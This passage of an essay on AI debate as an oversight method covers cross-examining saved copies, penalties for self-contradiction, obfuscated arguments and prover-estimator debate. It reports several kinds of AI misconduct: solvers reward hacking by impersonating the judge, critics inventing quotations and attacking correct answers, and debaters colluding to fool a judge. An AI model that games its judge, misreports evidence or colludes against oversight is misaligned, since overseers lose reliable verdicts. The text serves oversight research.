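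Strong agreement among a model's samples can therefore be a poor reason to trust its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed fifty GPT-4.1 samples per question on difficult multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of that agreement came from the model's preference for options in certain positions, which would matter less in a debate about what a phrase meant. A smaller check on Claude models found similar overconfidence.

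Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten comparisons. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, and the share of problems on which they got fewer than half their attempts right fell from 37% to 14%. A debater that reasons before answering should therefore make fewer mistakes, but its copies will be less likely to expose the ones it does make.

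*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in medicine, where models that applied concepts more consistently also repeated known clinical mistakes more often. This pattern appeared across models, but within a single model, being more consistent about a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it.

Stable errors are a problem for debate because the opponent is usually a copy of the same model. If both debaters have the same false belief about octahedrons, neither has any reason to ask about it. A different model might notice the error. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But a different model is worse at predicting how the debater's copies will answer, and the honest debater relies on those predictions to find the flaw in a long argument. One compromise is to keep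 a copy as the opponent and let a different model ask some of the questions. Even then, some errors will get through, since Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

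## What makes self-contradiction costly to a debater

Catching a debater in a contradiction is useful only if the debater is penalized for it. The debater can lose only the judge's verdict, so the penalty depends first on how the judge treats contradictions. If developers use debate for training, the penalty also depends on how the verdict changes the model.

### The rule that a proven lie loses

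Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a single proven lie loses the whole debate, however good the rest of the case is. The judge only has to look for a lie, rather than weigh two long arguments about a subject she doesn't understand. A quotation from a saved copy that contradicts the debater is evidence she can recognise.

The assumption will often be false, especially early in training, when both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues defended it by considering only the best strategy. If a judge who follows the rule prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, then an honest debater has at least an even chance of winning against every opponent, and no dishonest strategy does as well. This holds however the judge decides debates between two liars.

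It may matter a lot in training, however, because a model learns by making small changes and keeping those that earn more reward. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a model that lies may gain nothing by lying a little less. Barnes and colleagues worried that such a model might never learn to debate honestly.

A commenter replied that the reward could still favor honesty. If debates tend to end when one side catches the other in a lie, the more frequent liar will usually lose, because its first provable lie tends to come sooner. How much this helps depends on when the judge stops reading. Suppose each debater takes ten turns, and the opponent has a 60% chance of telling a provable lie on each turn. The table shows how a debater's chance of winning changes as it becomes more honest, if the judge tosses a coin whenever the rule doesn't settle the debate.

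| Debater's chance of a provable lie in each turn | Chance of winning if the judge reads all ten turns | Chance of winning if the first proven lie ends the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 20% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 80% | 94% |
| 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A judge who reads everything will nearly always find a lie on both sides, so a debater who cuts its rate of lies from 60% to 20% raises its chance of winning by only five percentage points. If the debate instead ends at the first proven lie, the same cut raises the chance by 29 points. But this rule also penalizes an honest debater whose copies sometimes contradict each other by accident.

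The commenter added that much depends on how strongly judges reward a debater for exposing a contradiction on an irrelevant point. A debater who has no other defense will argue that the point doesn't matter. The judge then has to decide what matters to the argument, which is the kind of question the rule was supposed to help her avoid.

### How a lost debate changes the model

The operator discards the copy that answers a question in cross-examination whether or not its answer loses the debate, so the result makes no difference to that copy. Any lasting penalty has to change the model's weights, which all the copies share.

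In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the more successful attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the adjustment after each attempt is proportional to:

(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y after reading text x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more likely. R is the reward that followed, and b is the average reward for comparable attempts. Suppose a debater wins half its debates from a certain point, but only 20% of those in which it changes the meaning of a word it used earlier. R − b is then negative on average for responses that make this change, so training makes them rarer.

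*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained one model to play both sides of a debate. For each problem, the system picks one turn of the debate at random. It generates the earlier turns once, tries several responses at the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each response to a verdict. It updates the weights using only the responses at the chosen turn. Training the same weights in both roles over many debates could teach a model to expose contradictions when it attacks and avoid them when it defends.

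Their debates did not include cross-examination. Anyone who adds it will have to decide whether to train on the copies' answers as well as the main turns. If they do, the copies will learn to give answers that help the debater win. A copy has no way to determine which answer would help in a particular debate, but it could learn habits that help on average, such as being vague. If developers train only on the main turns, the copies' answers will change only as a side effect. This gives the model less direct practice at evasion, but also less practice at answering carefully.

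The judge also has to penalize contradictions often enough to deter them. Suppose a dishonest debater would win 30% of its debates by sticking to one meaning. If it switches meanings, it wins 60% of the time when the judge misses the contradiction and never when the judge notices. Switching wins more debates unless the judge notices at least half of the contradictions, so a judge who notices only 40% of them is training the model to switch. Cross-examination can give the judge clearer evidence of a contradiction, but she may still fail to act on it.

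Telling a debater to be consistent is a poor substitute for rewarding consistency. Kenton and colleagues told one debater, the critic, to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. But the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and it learned in training to attack correct solutions anyway. Training can also override a harmful instruction. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" when it was meant to be misleading the judge. Training brought its peak accuracy back to about the level of solvers without that instruction.

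When people use debate only to check an answer, losing doesn't change the model, so the penalty for self-contradiction affects it only through habits learned in earlier training. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate is only reliable if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge, perhaps by never asking each other the damaging question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training models through debate first, then sometimes holding a full debate when the models are in use.

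Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar oversight methods in production.

### Why training might never settle

Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium, which would mean that one side can always gain by changing its strategy. They show how this happens with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each team is a pair of copies that loses unless both make the same move.

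Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the teams draw if both fail to match. If everyone chooses at random, each team matches a third of the time and the game is even. If one team then plays rock every time, it always matches, while its opponents usually don't, so it wins seven games in nine and loses one. But the other team can respond by always playing paper, which wins every game until the first team switches to scissors.

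No other combination of strategies is stable either. Suppose one team fails to match with probability d. Its opponents could always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors, and their expected scores for these three strategies average d, so at least one strategy scores d or more. In an equilibrium, each team would therefore have to score at least the other team's d. Since the two scores add up to zero, both teams would have to match every time. Teammates who choose separately can only match every time by always playing the same fixed move, which the other team can beat with a different fixed move.

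The teammates lack a shared secret. If they could see the same die roll and their opponents couldn't, they could match each other's moves every time and still be unpredictable. The game would then have the usual equilibrium, with each move equally likely.

Game theorists study the same difficulty in players with imperfect recall, who forget some of what they knew or did earlier in a game. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) explains that a player using a mixed strategy chooses a whole plan at random and has to remember it. A forgetful player has to use a behavioural strategy, randomising separately at each decision. The two kinds of strategy are equivalent for players who remember everything.

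Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave an example of a finite game that has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) presents a version of it as a penalty shoot-out. The kicker has to choose a side twice, forgets the first choice before making the second, and can only score if the two match. If the kicker chooses left with probability p the first time and q the second, and the goalkeeper dives left with probability g, the chance of a goal is:

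pq(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 − q)g

A kicker who chooses a side at random scores a quarter of the time against a goalkeeper who dives each way half the time. A kicker who always chooses left scores half the time, but then the goalkeeper can dive left and save every shot. Whatever the goalkeeper does, the kicker's best reply is to settle on one side, and the goalkeeper's best reply to that is to dive to the same side.

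Barnes and colleagues had good reason to worry, since a game between forgetful copies may have no equilibrium. Wichardt's example doesn't show that cross-examination is such a game, because every team in rock-paper-scissors needs to be unpredictable, while an honest debater with a sound argument gains nothing by hiding what it meant. If honesty wins reliably, two honest debaters could be in equilibrium. The problem is more serious where a liar has a real chance of winning by choosing a meaning that its opponent doesn't expect. It may be hard to tell which kind of game a particular set of rules creates, since *Imperfect-Recall Games* also shows that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is computationally hard.

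A debater could choose a meaning at random and write it in private notes that only its own saved copies can read. This could give the copies the shared secret that the rock-paper-scissors teams lacked, so they would agree without being predictable. The honest debater would then have to ask the copies what they meant instead of working it out, and in a very long argument it can't ask about everything.

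*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) defines weaker kinds of equilibrium that always exist in finite games. Roughly, in these equilibria no player would gain by changing its choice at one decision point while keeping its other choices the same. Random play in the team version of rock-paper-scissors meets this kind of condition, because no player can do better by changing alone.

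Copies that share weights change together, though. Suppose both members of a team play rock with probability 1/3 + 2ε and each of the other moves with probability 1/3 − ε. Against a team that plays at random, their average score rises from 0 to 6ε². This gain is tiny when ε is small, so training might stay near random play for a while. But random play is unstable, because any shared preference raises the score a little and a stronger one raises it more.

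Training may not reach an equilibrium even where one exists. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that a contest between two teams can be treated as a game between two forgetful players. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) states that standard learning methods such as gradient descent may fail to converge in team games, even when each player has only two options.

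Kenton and colleagues looked for instability in their own debates by matching each debater with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both sides improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling, though the learning rate had been cut to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. The result is encouraging for debate in general, but it provides little evidence about cross-examination because the debaters never had to agree with separate copies of themselves.

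### Early experiments with language models

The first experiments mostly hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), members of New York University's debate team served as debaters and judges. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so the dishonest one had to invent a story before reading the honest one's case. This is a weaker form of the isolation that saved copies provide, and it lasts only for the first turn. Judges could question the debaters openly, but no one questioned earlier copies of them. Debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

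Kenton and colleagues' review reports better results from Khan and colleagues in 2024, who used language models and also hid the text from the judge. Software verified quotations, so debaters couldn't pass off invented passages as real. Kenton and colleagues' own 2024 experiments gave mixed results when the judge could see as much as the debaters. In both studies, the transcript was the main check on the debaters, though some versions let the judge question them openly. Elasky and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues found no significant benefit from such questions, and they got the same result in their own preliminary test with a Qwen model.

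In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by having a model argue against itself about passages the judge couldn't see. The training made judges more accurate. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so it had to defend the wrong one half the time, and the transcript was the only check on what it said.

Later studies used weaker models as judges instead of hiding a text from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, so it captures only part of the gap between people and much more capable systems. It adds that a weaker model may capture more of that gap, but may also reason so badly that its verdicts are a very noisy training signal.

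### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in a difficult American maths competition. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was correct and was kept fixed throughout. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solver's solution. In the debate condition, the same model that played the solver also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

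Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at about 74.7%, versus 72.6% without a critic, and then held steady instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

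This is good evidence that a critic's objections can affect what a model learns. We can learn almost nothing from it about self-contradiction, because each debater spoke only once in the main experiment. The critic responded to the solver's written solution and could not ask what any step meant.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Some of its objections identified genuine gaps, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped this judge considerably, although the reply was also full of capital letters and accusations.

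Cross-examination wouldn't work if debaters could invent quotations, because the judge has to know that a copy really gave the answer a debater attributes to it. The 2020 rules addressed a similar problem by letting debaters cite earlier text by number, with a guarantee that the text was accurate. An operator could insert the copies' answers into the transcript in the same way.

Even accurate evidence may not persuade the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well, but made slow progress when it had to convince a fixed judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. A debater could also know exactly where its opponent had changed what it meant and still fail to convince the judge.

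Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't object to a critic that lies. They keep only the solver's first answer when the model is in use, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a critic may contradict itself as long as the solver learns to give better answers. But if the judge doesn't penalize the contradiction, it may reward the solver wrongly.

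The July 2026 report on training models through debate shows how this can happen, describing a critic that praised a solution and then condemned it. Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths problems, using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the four-turn version, the solver proposed a solution, the critic responded, the solver replied and the critic had the last word. The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because it rejected many correct solutions. When the researchers used the Qwen model as the judge, accuracy fell more slowly and by less.

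The critic's two contradictory statements were in the same short transcript, so discovering the contradiction didn't require a saved copy. The judge didn't penalise the reversal, which apparently helped the critic win. Better detection would not have solved the problem, because the judge could already see both statements.

The researchers blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct, and didn't let the solver answer the critic's final statement. They suggested having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily if the solver could show that an objection was spurious. The older rule that a debater proven to have lied loses might also have worked, if the judge could follow it.

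The solver's answers still became more accurate during training, and with the weaker judge they improved more than in the version with no critic. But each version was run only once. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems from the start, so it had less to learn from debate.

### Debates without training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a cheaper stand-in for it in 2026. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Each problem took about 52,500 responses and cost around $500. A weaker model then scored each possible debate. The debaters saw only the text of the debate, and no one questioned them.

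Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by selecting the best of n responses. It draws n responses at random from a pool of N and keeps the one with the highest score. If rank N is the best, the chance of ending up with the response at rank i is:

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

If there are 50 solutions, the highest-scoring one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and about an 18% chance with ten. The method therefore favours responses that persuade the judge, as training would, but it can't produce tactics that never appear among the original responses.

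On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score made the solver win more often but get fewer answers right. Adding a critic corrected this. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most effective criticisms or replies made no clear difference to accuracy. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

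That last result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic kept fixed while the solver trained was no better than having no critic. Training puts much more pressure on the debaters than choosing among 50 responses does, so a fixed critic may be good enough at first but fail once the solver learns to get past it. If so, a debater will also need practice at cross-examination to keep up with an opponent that is learning to evade questioning.

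Arcadia Alignment turned off the models' private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for flaws while writing its criticism. It would often claim to have found a flaw, correct itself and try another. By the time it found a real one, its earlier false claims had given the judge reason to distrust it. A useful judge would have to distinguish this kind of honest correction from the reversal that helped a critic in the July experiment.

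Elasky and colleagues ruled out open reversals. Their critic had to agree or disagree with the solution before the speeches began, and neither debater could switch sides. The debaters exchanged written speeches, and nobody asked them questions. In the pairings where debate helped, verdicts with and without rebuttals matched 94% to 99% of the time, so few verdicts can have depended on what a debater said later.

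In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In the other two, the critic seemed to make the judge check less. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of these verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In cross-examination, a judge that summarises objections instead of testing them might report that a copy of the debater had said "the ice alone" and that the debater now says "the ice and the air", without seeing that the change destroys the argument.

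*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used an instruction to hold its debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, to one coherent line of argument over three short turns. The researchers expected that without it, a model trained to be truthful might use ambiguous language to drift away from a false answer it had to defend. The instruction kept the dishonest debater arguing for the false answer.

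These debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with the debaters facing only the transcript. In the consultancy version, the judge could question the consultant openly, and the consultant had the same instruction to be coherent. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Open questioning and the instruction were therefore not enough to help judges there, but the study can't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of asking questions. It also didn't penalise debaters for breaking the instruction or train them on the verdicts.

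### The experiment nobody has published

No one appears to have published a test of cross-examining saved copies of language models in a debate, even though such copies are easy to make. Two experiments described earlier each did part of this. The Hangman study questioned separate branches of a conversation, but the model had no opponent and no reward for winning. In *LM vs LM*, one model cross-examined another, but the model being questioned could see its previous answers.

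The debate experiments support parts of the case for cross-examination. Kenton and colleagues showed that training on debate verdicts can improve a model's answers, so a penalty for contradictions could also affect what the model learns. The July study showed that the penalty won't have this effect if the judge ignores contradictions. Neither study shows whether isolated copies of a debater would keep giving the same answer once training rewarded them for being evasive, or whether an honest debater would learn which questions to ask.

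The choice of problems also limits what these results can show. The meaning a debater gives a word rarely affects whether a program passes its tests or a maths answer is correct. The iceberg puzzle, by contrast, is hard to judge because "displacement" and "the iceberg" have several reasonable meanings. A model that seems consistent about algebra may have had little to gain from contradicting itself.

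A direct test would need questions of that kind and a way to isolate the effect of the copy's ignorance. Researchers could run the same debates in three ways: with no questions, with questions to a copy that has read the whole debate, and with questions to a copy saved just after the disputed statement. Both copies would get identical questions, and the judge would see their answers in the same format. If the dishonest debater won less often only when the copy hadn't seen the later debate, the copy's ignorance would be the likely reason. Researchers would then have to train the debaters under each set of rules, since a copy that answers frankly at first may learn not to after thousands of debates.

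## What a debater can still do while staying consistent

Cross-examination penalises a debater for changing its story. But a debater that sticks to one story can still win with a false conclusion if the argument is long enough that nobody can find the mistake. It can also win with a true conclusion and use its choice of evidence to convey something the judge never asked about. Barnes and Christiano described the first problem in December 2020.

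### A false step that neither debater can find

In an obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The argument has many steps and few are false, so the honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being false.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument without deciding where the flaw will be. It starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and is substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily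 defend a false answer.

Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. The arguments were less obviously useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater had easier tricks such as ambiguity. This may be why the problem became clear only after cross-examination and the other new rules made those tricks harder to use.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. The debaters are asked whether it has any. The honest debater says yes, because a standard test shows that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and argues:

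1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number. It can therefore only guess, and the dishonest debater then splits the chosen range in two again. The smaller factor lies below the square root of RSA-2048, which is about 2¹⁰²⁴, so narrowing that range to a single number takes about 1,000 halvings. A debater that guesses every time has almost no chance of reaching the factor.

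Cross-examination keeps the false step in one place, but it doesn't help the honest debater find it, because the claims are already precise. If the honest debater asks ten saved copies whether there is a factor in a particular range, all ten will say no, and for almost every range they will be right. If it asks where the argument goes wrong, every copy can truthfully say that it doesn't know.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of the steps must be wrong but it can't tell which. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably has no flaw, and another who says it probably does. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

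Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would make a real debate fail. The honest debater could explain that checking its own proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being true, there is a 37% chance that all of them are true.

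### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real models to have that. They hoped models would learn concepts that let them go straight to the important part of an argument, even if the whole argument was too long for anyone to write out. They later called this hope "overly optimistic".

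Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those with a polynomial-length proof that an efficient checker can verify using random choices. That makes debate much less useful. If there were enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for flaws.

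Barnes and Christiano replace the NEXP guarantee with a more modest rule, under which an argument should be trusted only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if the argument were wrong. The argument must either be short enough to search or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. For example, long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, even if the expert can't write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

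They think researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what models learn from data without checking each answer through debate. Most later work on the problem takes the first approach.

### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a game in which a debater can win by being suitably uncertain about where a flaw lies. Under earlier rules, a debater that can't identify a flaw loses, so, as Buhl and colleagues note, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. The new game is supposed to make obfuscation a losing strategy. It works as follows:

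1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and an agreed rule determines whether the main claim would then be true. Alice scores points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
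5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Let p be Bob's earlier probability, and let v be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Let a be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". With k rounds left after the current one, Alice's score for the round is:

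a(v − p) / ρᵏ

Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. The number ρ is at least 1 and measures how sensitive an argument may be to small errors. Dividing by ρᵏ makes later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can make up for what she lost earlier.

Obfuscation no longer gives a debater an advantage. Suppose Alice gives a false argument with ten necessary steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is false, and that each step has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a step, says that 90% is too low and has a person judge it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

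Alice could gain an advantage if she knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. A commenter raised this problem in response to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the method. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw if Bob can also see her thoughts or context. He accepted that a stronger prover could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Like cross-examination, the method relies on each debater knowing roughly what the other knows.

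### When an honest argument can win

Bob can also abuse the game. Suppose Alice's ten-step argument is correct, and Bob again says the conclusion is false and each step has a 90% chance of being true. Alice knows all ten steps are true, but Bob is only 10 percentage points off on whichever one she picks. If he spreads his doubt over ten new steps in every round, his error on the remaining claim after five rounds is 1 in 100,000. Alice then gains almost nothing from the final human judgement.

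Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. Take the correct answers to the subclaims and replace them with random ones, so that each answer has at most probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are arranged and for every ε:

P(the verdict on the main claim changes) ≤ ρε

Their example is a claim that most published studies show a drug to be effective. If 60 out of 90 studies support the drug, the claim fails once 15 of those 60 are wrong. Choosing the 15 at random gives each of the 60 a 1/4 chance of being wrong and always changes the verdict, so ρ is 4. In an argument with ten necessary steps, a single false step always changes the verdict. Choosing that step at random gives each step a 1/10 chance of being false, so ρ is 10.

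The game needs stability for completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover will win, but not for soundness, the guarantee that a good estimator can stop a dishonest prover from profiting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, a correct argument that depends on many delicate steps may lose, though an obfuscated falsehood still shouldn't win.

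Barnes praised the technical work but said in a comment that it doesn't solve the examples she started with. She had asked how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a judge can always reject both to avoid being fooled. Her objection seems right for any long argument in which every step must be correct, such as a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical subclaims as computer-checkable proofs and reserving their protocol for claims that rest on evidence.

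One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Ten studies that use the same faulty dataset may look like ten reasons to believe a claim when they are only one.

### The corrected theorem and its costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues issued a corrected version of their main theorem in July 2026. The 2025 version required an honest argument to withstand errors up to a chosen size, and that size also determined how quickly the stakes rose from round to round. The corrected theorem uses the definition above, which covers errors of every size, and requires it to hold at every point Alice's argument might reach, with ρ now setting the stakes.

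If Alice splits claims d times, an honest Alice can expect to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. When she gives wrong answers, the right Bob can reduce her average score to at most:

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. With ρ = 4 and five splits, training has to detect a difference of only about 1/4,096 between always being right and always being wrong.

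The guarantee covers Alice's average over many questions, so she may still gain from lying on a particular one. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting estimates that Alice could tell apart from the truth, and those corrections require the true answers, which take exponential computing power to find. A developer would have to hope that training finds a good Bob some other way. The proof's bound on the size of Bob's strategy also includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

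*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bets with a simpler game for the same class of problems. Alice says whether each subclaim is true, and loses immediately if her answers don't support her previous claim. She also loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues from there.

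If Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support her claim when most do not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than 1 in 4 chance of finding a false answer. If she says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

With ρ = 4 and five splits, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Over about 4,700 debates, he would catch it with 99% probability. Splitting every claim into 99 parts five times would instead produce more than nine billion final claims to check. Alice must stick to the answers she has given, and Bob doesn't need to know which one is false. Honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other debater does.

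Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best any such method can do. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual verdicts, it needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts to verify the argument reliably, however many questions it asks Alice. When every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the checker has to examine a substantial share of the final claims.

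### What the new game leaves out

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities and can't explain why a subclaim is misleading or ask a saved copy of Alice what she meant by it. Alice is isolated only in the last round, when the operator questions her without showing her the rest of the debate, so that her answers come from a single fixed proof. But the mathematics assumes that each subclaim has a definite meaning. In ordinary English, Alice could still say that "the iceberg" means whatever makes Bob's probability look wrong.

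*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes designing a protocol that brings back counterarguments, and then cross-examination, without bringing back obfuscated arguments. Another problem on the list is to formally define a kind of honesty that is weaker than correctness. The existing theorems guarantee nothing when a question has no perfect answer, but a useful protocol should at least get the model's best guess.

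### An attempt to train the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether language models can learn to play prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. After every batch of debates, they trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to a stronger model's verdicts. After every fifth batch, they also trained the prover to earn more reward.

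Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed during training, and Guan and Hou thought an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Larger models showed no clear improvement either, although training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

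Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't necessarily produce strategies that models can learn, but they say this doesn't refute the theory. They make a stronger claim in their abstract, that debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, which gives that claim little support. The small models' failure to learn the basic game is a discouraging start, but the debates were short and the experiment didn't measure obfuscation, so it didn't test whether the game stops obfuscated arguments.

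Kenton and colleagues had more success training a more capable model on a simpler debate, so the failure doesn't extend to all debate training. But they tested misaligned debaters only by instructing them to mislead, which they call a relatively mild test, and they leave models that have learned deceptive behaviour to future work.

### Passing on a secret while telling the truth

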